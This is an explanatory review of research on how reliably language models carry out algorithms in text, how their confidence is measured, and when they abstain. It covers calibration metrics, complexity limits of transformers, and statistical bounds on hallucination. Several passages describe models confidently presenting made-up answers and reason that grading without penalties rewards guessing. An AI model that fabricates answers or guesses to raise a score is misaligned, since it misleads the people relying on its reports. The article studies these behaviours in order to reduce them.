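# Do language models execute algorithms reliably, and do they abstain when they cannot?

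## What it means to execute an algorithm, to be calibrated and to abstain

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. People use these models to write prose, to answer factual questions, and to do tasks that have a known algorithm, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. An algorithm is a fixed sequence of steps that gives the right answer if every step is done correctly. An ordinary computer program almost always carries out the steps correctly, but a language model that works through them in writing can make a mistake, and its wrong answer often reads just like a right one. How reliably do language models carry out algorithms, and do they decline to answer when they cannot?

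Research on these two questions developed separately. Some studies tested models on classical algorithms, while others compared models' confidence with their accuracy. Studies began to join the two lines of research in 2025 and 2026, but Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) still describe them as "separate but related" in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*.

### Text, one token at a time

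A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the network and $\oplus$ means appending the new token. Each pass through the network does a limited amount of work, and nothing survives from one pass to the next except the text itself. (Real systems do store some intermediate values to save time, but the network could recompute all of them from the text.) Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets the person may read the board and add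 a single word.

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its final answer. It lets the model spread a calculation that is too long for one pass over many passes, roughly as a person would by writing down intermediate results. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought.

A model's chain of thought need not explain how it reached its answer. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A procedure could add ten to each number when writing it down and subtract the ten before the next calculation. It would still reach 42, but someone reading its notes would get every intermediate value wrong. So a grader can check whether each written line follows from the one before, but cannot tell from the lines alone what the network computed.

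### Carrying out the steps and writing a program for them

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separates planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). Running an algorithm in text is execution in this sense, since the procedure is already known and the model has to apply it to a particular input without running a program.

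Writing a program that performs the procedure is different from executing it, because a computer then does the steps. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, using 40 tasks that ranged from arithmetic to graph algorithms and hard optimisation problems. Six models first reasoned in ordinary language, with code forbidden, and got 17.21% of the answers right. They then wrote a Python program and traced it themselves in text, and got 17.37%, a difference well within chance. When a Python interpreter ran the same programs, accuracy rose to 48.84%.

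The six models were small or older ones, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so their absolute scores don't show how well the best systems of late 2026 perform. The difference between the conditions is more useful. Even with the interpreter, more than half of the attempts failed, so writing a correct program is a separate skill with its own failure rate.

A correct output is also weak evidence that a model executed the algorithm. *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5-Turbo could trace eight sorting routines on lists of 10 to 40 numbers. The model often gave the right result for famous routines such as insertion sort but failed on less common ones, even for short lists. Accuracy depended little on how much computation a routine required. The paper took this as support for the hypothesis that the model was not simulating the famous routines,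 since a model can sort a list without tracing the code. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) raises the same caution about a different kind of neural network, which learns from the recorded intermediate states of insertion sort.

### One slip in a sorting run

Bubble sort compares neighbouring numbers from left to right and swaps any pair in the wrong order. Each pass moves the largest remaining number to the right end, so the next pass can stop one place earlier. Sorting the list 4 3 1 2 takes six comparisons. The table below compares a correct run with an invented one in which a model misses the swap at step 5.

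| Step | Positions compared | Correct run | Run with a slip | Right, given the list before it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 | yes |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 1 4 2 | 3 1 4 2 | yes |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 1 2 4 | 3 1 2 4 | yes |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 1 3 2 4 | 1 3 2 4 | yes |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 3 2 4 | no |
| 6 | 1 and 2 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 3 2 4 | yes |

Step accuracy is the share of single steps that a model carries out correctly, given the state before each step. Here it is five out of six, or 83%. Step 6 counts as correct even though the list is already wrong, because the procedure requires leaving 1 and 3 alone at that point. Whole-run accuracy is the share of runs without any mistake, so this run counts as a failure.

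Many experiments use a third measure, the final answer alone, which can differ from the other two. Suppose the model had written 1 2 3 4 at step 6, perhaps because sorted lists look familiar. The final answer would be right, but the run would contain two wrong steps. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reproduces a real example, in which Google's PaLM 2 sorts four words alphabetically. The annotation marks the fourth step as a mistake, but the final list is in the right order. Some researchers therefore score the written steps too. The "derivation accuracy" in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) generally requires both correct intermediate operations and a correct result. More often, however, a wrong step does make the final answer wrong, as *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2024)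 reports for bubble sort and four other algorithms.

The gap between step accuracy and whole-run accuracy widens with instance size (here, the length of the list). If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and the model never corrects a mistake, a run of $t$ steps succeeds with probability $p^t$. Sinha and colleagues define a model's horizon length as the first step at which its whole-run accuracy drops below a chosen level $s$, usually one half. Under these assumptions, the horizon length is about $\ln s / \ln p$. With $s = 1/2$, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula for intuition only, since real models do not keep a constant step accuracy and sometimes correct themselves.

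### Confidence and how to score it

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three sources of a model's confidence: the probabilities the network assigns to its own tokens, a figure the model states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. These can disagree, and most users see only the text. It also matters whether the model gives its estimate before or after attempting the task. The experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked for it beforehand. For single-step tasks, the researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the problem before predicting its success.

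A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Overconfidence is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% of the answers right, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

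Now take a model that states 0.9 on each of 100 problems and solves 60. Its overconfidence is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each of the 60 right answers costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 40 wrong ones costs 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 0.6 + 32.4 = 33, and over 100 problems that makes 0.33. Lower is better.

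Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\rvert$$

All of this model's answers fall in one bin, so its ECE equals its overconfidence, 0.30. With several bins, the two can differ, because overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others in the overall mean but not in the ECE. The choice of bins also affects the ECE, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers seldom justify their choice.

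AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether a model is more confident when it is right, which neither overconfidence nor ECE does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

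The measures can give different results. Suppose two other models also solve 60 of the 100 problems. One assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every problem. The other assigns 0.9 to 60 problems, of which it solves 54, and 0.15 to the remaining 40, of which it solves 6.

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on everything | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
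| 0.6 on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on 60 problems, 0.15 on 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.875 |

The model in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust because it is the same for every answer. Such uniform confidence is plausible. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three open models on mathematics problems and found that their stated confidence clustered on a few high values for both right and wrong answers.

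Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense rate AUROC as less useful in deployment than calibration, which seems to undervalue it for abstention. Under a rule such as "decline below 0.5", the third model would answer 60 problems and get 54 right, while the second would still answer all 100. Calibration matters when choosing the cut-off, but no cut-off would help the second model, because its confidence never varies.

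### Three situations in which abstaining is right

Abstention means declining to give an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as abstention if it refrains from answering directly, whether by admitting a lack of knowledge, stating uncertainty or pointing out what makes the question unanswerable.

One reason to abstain is that a question is underdetermined, meaning that its answer does not follow from the information available. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give after a vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. Nobody can calculate the dose without the dog's weight. A model that makes up a weight and calculates a dose from it produces a hallucination, a plausible false statement that it presents as true.

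An infeasible instance is fully specified but has no solution. For example, four ones cannot make 24 by ordinary arithmetic. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built infeasible mazes by blocking a junction that every valid path shared, then used a search program to confirm that no path remained. The best reply to an infeasible instance is "No solution exists", which is a provable claim.

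A beyond-capacity instance has a solution, but the model cannot reliably find it. Bubble sort on 40 numbers takes 780 comparisons. By the simple formula above, a model with a step accuracy of 99.9% would complete the sort about 46% of the time, and one with 99.99% about 92% of the time. The first model should therefore say that it cannot sort the list reliably by hand, while the second should go ahead. The right response depends on the model as well as the problem, and it can change if the weaker model gets a longer token limit or a Python interpreter.

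This makes the third situation harder to test. A solver can settle whether a maze is passable or blocked, but researchers have to run a model on a problem repeatedly to find out whether the problem is beyond that model's capacity. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call a problem solvable for a model if more than half of its sampled answers are right. This threshold is a convention. A 40% chance of a right answer may be acceptable when an error would do little harm, while 90% may be too low when lives depend on the result.

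Papers use the word "unsolvable" differently. Guan and colleagues include problems that have solutions a given model tends to miss, whereas Peng and colleagues reserve the word for problems that contradict themselves, and they train models to label the two cases differently. The distinction also matters for honesty, because a model that says "no solution exists" is right about the blocked maze, but if it says so about the 40 numbers, it is making a false claim as well as declining the task.

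Models can also err by over-abstaining, which means declining problems they could have answered correctly. Benchmarks measure both recall, the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were warranted. Recall alone is not enough, because a useless model that declines every problem would have perfect recall.

Researchers differ on whether "abstention" covers refusals of harmful requests. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), includes them. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish refusals on grounds of safety or policy from abstention under uncertainty. The narrower sense is the useful one for work on algorithms, because a model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may well be able to do so, and its refusal gives no information about whether it can recognise the limits of its competence.

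An empty or cut-off output is not abstention either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave reasoning models mathematics problems with missing or faulty information, told them that they could reply "I don't know", and stopped each response at 10,000 tokens. Some responses abstained correctly, some invented an answer, and others never reached a conclusion. When one problem used an undefined operation, a model noticed the gap, reconsidered, noticed it again and continued until it reached the token limit. Such a run contains no false answer, but the user cannot tell whether the problem was faulty, the problem was too hard for the model, or the limit was too low.

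## What has been proved about the limits of execution and the incentive to guess

When a language model makes a mistake in a long computation, its network may be incapable of that computation, or training may have failed to find a network that can do it. If the model then states the wrong result confidently, the way developers train and grade models may be part of the reason. Theorists have proved results about each of these possible causes, all under assumptions that real models only partly meet.

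### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token in two stages. Attention forms a weighted average of information from the tokens up to that point, and a small feedforward network then transforms the result. Each layer uses only the outputs of the layer below it, so the hardware can process all the tokens of a prompt at once. The number of sequential steps in one pass therefore depends on the number of layers, and a longer prompt adds only parallel computation.

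A language model doesn't use more computation per pass on a harder question. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, counted the operations that Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs on prompts of 17 tokens. The total was 109,243,372,873 every time, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or contained an equation.

Some tasks seem to need more sequential steps as the input gets longer. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone calls out a long list of swaps. The obvious way to find the final order is to apply the swaps one at a time, because each new order depends on the one before. A finite automaton works this way, with a fixed number of states (here, the 120 possible orders of the cups). It reads one symbol at a time and moves to a new state according to a fixed table.

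William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the circuit class TC0, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC0 describes what a constant number of parallel layers can compute. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates can solve when, as the input grows, their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows only polynomially. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a given number of its inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the transformer's parallel design, and expect similar limits for any architecture that is equally easy to run in parallel.

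Sorting is in TC0, because a number's place in the sorted list is the count of smaller numbers plus one, and threshold gates can do all the counts at the same time. The theorem limits which problems a transformer can solve in one pass, whatever algorithm people usually use for them, so it does not rule out sorting, even though bubble sort takes many sequential steps.

The problem of following five cups, by contrast, is complete for a class called NC1, which contains TC0. "Complete" means that every other problem in NC1 reduces to it, so if TC0 circuits could follow the cups, the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no single network can handle lists of swaps of every length in one pass, although a large enough network may well handle twenty swaps.

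### What a chain of thought adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much a transformer gains if it may write $t(n)$ tokens before it answers a question of length $n$. A chain of $t$ tokens links $t$ passes in sequence. They write $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the problems that such a transformer can solve, and prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

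Here $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t$ steps, and $\mathsf{SPACE}(s)$ contains those it can solve with about $s$ cells of memory. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a head that moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols according to a fixed table. A second upper bound limits $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ to problems solvable in about $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps.

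The proof of the left-hand inclusion builds a network that simulates one step of a Turing machine with each token. A transformer can only append to its text, so it cannot overwrite a tape. Instead, each token records one change, namely the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction in which the head moves. Before the next step, the network has to find the symbol now under the head:

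1. It adds up all the recorded moves to find the head's position.
2. It uses attention to look up the most recent token that wrote a symbol at that position. For the machine's input, it looks in the prompt.
3. Its feedforward network applies the machine's table to the symbol and the current state, which gives the next token.

Attention computes averages, so it represents positions as fractions with different denominators, which makes them hard to compare. Merrill and Sabharwal rescale them with the layer-norm hash, so that two representations match if and only if their positions are equal.

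Tracking the cups is much simpler. The network writes the current order of the cups as one token, looks up the next swap in the prompt, and writes the new order as the next token. A list of $n$ swaps therefore takes about $n$ tokens. The table gives the results for chains of different lengths.

| Tokens before the answer | Limit on what the transformer can solve | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| none | problems in TC0 | |
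| about $\log n$ | memory of about $\log n$ | no concrete reasoning problem identified |
| about $n$ | memory of about $n$ and time of about $n^2$ | following any finite automaton |
| about $n^2$ | memory of about $n^2$ and time of about $n^4$ | deciding whether a route connects two nodes in a network of one-way links |
| any polynomial in $n$ | polynomial time | every problem solvable in polynomial time |

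A logarithmic chain has only about ten tokens for an input of 1,000. With so few, the transformer still cannot solve the problem of one-way links, unless two more complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different turn out to be equal. The last row describes exactly what the transformer can solve, since the upper and lower limits meet. It is also the least practical, because Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running so many passes of a large model would usually be infeasible.

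The positive results assume an idealised transformer. Its attention divides its weight equally among some tokens and ignores the rest, whereas attention in a real model gives every token some weight. A token cannot attend to itself, and the network can normalise selected parts of its internal numbers separately, which standard designs do not allow. The upper limits hold with or without these changes. The assumption that precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length is mild, since for 100,000 tokens the base-2 logarithm is about 17, close to the 16 bits of a common number format. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues proved that a chain of thought also lets a transformer with finite precision and a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems, so the benefit of a chain does not depend on growing precision.

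Another assumption, that the formal transformer chooses each next token deterministically, matters more for mistakes in practice. Deployed models choose tokens with some randomness, so a real network could give the correct token the highest probability at every step and still produce an error when the software draws a different one.

### Whether training finds the network

A proof that no transformer can solve a problem also applies to every trained transformer. But a proof that some transformer can carry out an algorithm does not show that training will find it, a caveat Merrill and Sabharwal state in their conclusion. Later papers, such as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), prove theorems about learning as well.

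In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained networks with about a million parameters on strings of nested brackets. Each string corresponds to a tree, and one task was to output the brackets on the path to the deepest leaf. Networks trained on strings of 32 bracket pairs with a depth of 16 solved 99.8% of new strings at that depth, but 0.0% at other depths. The networks had enough capacity to represent a solution, but they had not learned a general one that worked at other depths.

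Training on many depths helped, and so did training on written intermediate steps, each of which pruned part of the tree. When Valle and Reid held out a middle range of depths for testing, accuracy was 80.5% without the steps and 98.0% with them. The steps also raised accuracy from 50.9% to 66.7% at depths above the training range, but lowered it from 39.6% to 21.6% at depths below it. Shallower trees need more pruning, so they required more steps than the networks had seen in training. Results from networks this small don't establish what happens in large ones, but the experiment separates the two questions cleanly, which is hard to do with a commercial model whose training data are secret.

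A trained model may also write the right kind of steps without using them as the theoretical construction does. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes work from Subbarao Kambhampati's lab in which replacing correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not harm a model's performance on a formal task. It also describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In Valle and Reid's experiment, however, replacing the steps with dots reduced accuracy on the held-out middle depths to 4.3%.

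The theory offers a partial explanation. Dots that are fixed in advance carry no intermediate results, so a transformer can process all of them in parallel. The dots let the model do more parallel computation, which may help on some tasks, but they do not lengthen the chain of dependent steps. To follow the cups through a long list of swaps, a model has to write something that depends on where the cups are.

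### The argument of "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Self-attention takes about $N^2 \cdot d$ operations for $N$ tokens, each represented by $d$ numbers. They argue that if a task needs more operations than the model performs, the model can complete it correctly only by accident. Their main theorem is that if a prompt of length $N$ contains a task of complexity $O(n^3)$ or higher, where $n$ is smaller than $N$, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". For the proof, they cite the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), by which a machine with substantially more time can solve some problems that no machine with less time can.

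Their examples include matrix multiplication and finding the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes in a network. They extend the argument to checking answers. If one AI agent claims to have found the shortest tour of 20 cities, a second agent checking the claim by brute force must compare it with about $6 \times 10^{16}$ routes. They conclude that agents cannot in general verify each other's work on such tasks.

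Landymore covered this paper in the press under the headline *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, and noted that the paper had not been peer-reviewed.

The argument's main weakness is that it treats the computation in one pass as the computation in a whole response. A transformer needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the Llama model, which has about 3.2 billion parameters, should need about 109 billion operations to read 17 tokens. Sikka and Sikka found the same figure. But a reply of 1,000 tokens needs about 1,000 more passes, which together take nearly sixty times as much computation. The total therefore depends on the length of the reply, which the prompt does not fix.

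Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem contradicts the general claim. It shows that their transformer, given a polynomial number of intermediate tokens, can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time, including matrix multiplication and shortest paths. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't support the claim either, because it compares machines with fixed time limits, whereas a longer chain of thought gives the model more time. The time hierarchy theorem also proves only that some problems need more time, not that any particular example does.

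Some of the examples have problems of their own. Sikka and Sikka's first task is to list every string of $k$ tokens from a vocabulary of $n$. No computer can write out an exponentially long list quickly. They add that a model could not even say how many such strings there are, but the answer is $n^k$. Checking that a 20-city tour is the shortest without shortcuts, as Sikka and Sikka specify, would take an ordinary program about two years at a billion routes per second, so the difficulty comes from brute force and has little to do with language models. Checking that a tour is shorter than some given length takes only 20 additions.

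Sikka and Sikka give two reasons to doubt that reasoning models can overcome the limit on computation per pass by writing long chains of thought. The first is that the basic operation of these models has the same limited complexity. This is true, but an algorithm breaks a large computation into small steps, and each pass only has to do one of them. The second reason, that token budgets are far smaller than many tasks require, is much better. The usual method for multiplying two 10 × 10 matrices takes 1,000 multiplications, which might fit into 10,000 tokens. For 100 × 100 matrices, it takes a million multiplications. At ten tokens each, they would need 10 million tokens, more than the context windows of about a million tokens that Sikka and Sikka cite.

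So a narrower version of Sikka and Sikka's claim holds. A model that must answer at once, or within a fixed number of tokens, cannot carry out a procedure that needs more steps than this allows. The limit depends on the token budget and on how compactly the model writes. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together, or a model combined with other software, can do more than one model alone.

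### Why a good predictor makes up facts

The statistical work on hallucination starts from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in a large collection of documents. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, from systematic ones, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, but no rule lets it work out what the person ate from other facts.

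Suppose a model is trained on many statements about people's lunches. New true statements will keep appearing, so a good predictor has to reserve some probability for them. It can estimate how much from the number of statements that occurred only once in its training data. If many occurred once, there are probably many others that the data does not include. This is the Good–Turing estimate from statistics. But the model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, which are vastly more numerous. When it generates an unseen statement, that statement is therefore almost always false.

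Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound. With $\widehat{MF}$ for the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number $n$ of training examples, they show that

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

with a probability of at least 99%, given an assumption that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. If half of the lunch statements appeared once, a calibrated model should get about half of those it generates wrong, even though its training data contained no errors.

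A model is "calibrated" here if the pieces of information it generates with a certain probability make up, on average, about that share of real text. The term does not refer to the confidence a model states in words. The bound does not apply to models that are not calibrated in this sense, and Kalai and Vempala expect later training to reduce hallucination by making models less calibrated.

Their framework also simplifies a great deal. The model generates text without a prompt. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework has no independent notion of truth, since a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A true statement missing from that source would count as a hallucination.

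Kalai and Vempala write that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts, and that mistakes on them may be reasoning errors rather than hallucinations. Their bound therefore does not predict any particular error rate in arithmetic or sorting.

### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

The later theory, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), covers prompts, "I don't know" as a response, and errors of every kind. It compares generating text with a task that looks easier, called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier must decide whether a plausible response is valid. Half of the test cases are valid responses from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random.

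Any language model can serve as such a classifier. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of possible errors, the classifier accepts a response when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of generated responses that are wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid responses. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It is the difference between how often the model generates a response that the classifier accepts and how often such responses occur in the training distribution.

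The proof has two cases, one for each kind of mistake the classifier can make. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, while the error makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test. The generation error is therefore at least twice the classification error from mistakes of this kind. If the classifier rejects valid responses, the model has given them too little probability, and the missing probability must have gone to errors, apart from small amounts that the other two terms cover.

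The bound can be nearly tight. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the classifier rejects every date. It is right about all the errors and wrong about all the valid cases, so its error rate is one half. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

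A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but if the training texts always give a date, its $\delta$ is 1, because it puts all its probability on a response that never occurs in those texts. Pretraining tends to push models away from such behaviour, because a model whose $\delta$ is not zero could lower its training loss by rescaling the probabilities of all the accepted responses together. Later training may not keep $\delta$ small. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison by OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

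For arbitrary facts, the reduction extends the earlier result to include prompts. The error rate is at least the singleton rate (the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data), minus corrections. If 20% of birthday facts appear once among 100 million examples, the corrections for sample size and the number of dates total about two percentage points, so the error rate is at least about 18% when $\delta$ is zero. With 10,000 examples, the sample-size correction is about 90 percentage points, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

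Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable. A program with a calculator and a fixed database could answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. Other researchers have claimed that hallucination is inevitable in a stronger sense. A Web Directions article objects to how people use such proofs, citing a 2025 reply by Suzuki and colleagues, who argue that hallucinations can become statistically negligible even if they are inevitable in principle. Both claims can be true, because a proof that some errors must occur doesn't show that they are frequent.

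### Letter counting and broken codes

The reduction also applies to errors that don't come from missing knowledge. In ten trials, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. Counting the letters takes only a short algorithm and no information beyond the question. They classify this as a poor-model error, meaning that the model cannot represent the right rule or has not fitted it well. One likely obstacle is that DeepSeek-V3 receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

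In the statistical theory, the best possible classification error in any family of models sets a floor on that family's generation errors. The computational theory is relevant to that floor because a transformer that has to follow the cups in one pass may belong to a family that cannot represent the rule for long lists. But the circuit theorems show only that such a transformer fails on some inputs. To get a positive error rate from the statistical bound, one would have to show that it fails on a substantial share of inputs.

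Kalai and colleagues use encryption as an example of a problem that is hard for every computer. Suppose the training texts contain the question "What is the decryption of this message?" for many messages, followed by correct answers. If the encryption is secure, no efficient method without the key can do much better than chance at telling whether a message matches an encrypted text. A model that cannot break the encryption is therefore poor at classifying these pairs, and by the theorem its rate of false decryptions is close to 100%, minus $\delta$. It can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but it then departs from the training texts, which always give an answer.

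The encrypted message is a beyond-capacity instance, since it has a solution that the model cannot find. The encryption result covers only questions whose right answers are also hard to recognise, and most beyond-capacity instances are less extreme. For example, a large number may be very hard to factor, but anyone can check proposed factors with one multiplication. Because valid factors are easy to recognise, the difficulty of classification gives no reason why a model must generate false ones. The same holds for sorting a list.

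### When answering pays

Pretraining may explain where false answers come from, but developers train their models further before release. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this training because most tests reward guessing. Their argument requires only an expected-value calculation.

Let $q$ be the probability that the model's best answer is right. A test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and subtracts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is

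$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining if $q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $q(1-t) - (1-q)t > 0$, which simplifies to $q > t$. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right, $q$, exceeds $t$. With no penalty for wrong answers, $t$ is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

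A grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, $c$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is $q \cdot 1 + (1-q) \cdot 0 = q$, which is higher than the score for abstaining if $q > c$. When $c = t$, this scheme is equivalent to the first, because adding $t/(1-t)$ to every score in the first scheme and multiplying by $1-t$ turns 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$ into 1, $t$ and 0.

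The two models discussed earlier sort 40 numbers by hand, with success rates of 46% and 92%. The table shows their expected scores if they attempt the task, assuming a faulty run never ends in the right list.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Score with a 46% chance | Score with a 92% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.08 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.16 | 0.68 |
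| 0.9 | 9 | −4.40 | 0.20 |

The weaker model should attempt the sort only in the first row, while the stronger one should always attempt it. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

The threshold also determines how long a computation a model should attempt. Under the idealised formula for the horizon length, a run is worth attempting if it has fewer than $\ln c / \ln p$ steps, where $c$ is the threshold, used as the required accuracy, and $p$ is the step accuracy. At a step accuracy of 99.9%, a threshold of 0.5 allows enough comparisons to bubble-sort 37 numbers, while a threshold of 0.9 allows only 105 comparisons, enough for 15 numbers.

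Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses another language model to rate responses from 1 to 10. Even there, an abstention might earn 3 or 4 points because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with some hallucinations earns 5 or 6. They propose that mainstream benchmarks state a confidence threshold and the penalty for errors in each question's instructions. If the threshold is explicit, the best behaviour at every threshold is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds it. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) recommends the same pattern of positive scores for right answers, zero for uncertainty and negative scores for errors.

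The derivation is sound and shows that a model which maximises its score on such a test would guess, but it does not show how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks. The review covered how benchmarks score answers, not the rewards that developers use in training, which may differ. Experiments that change the reward for abstaining and measure the effect are better evidence about what causes the guessing.

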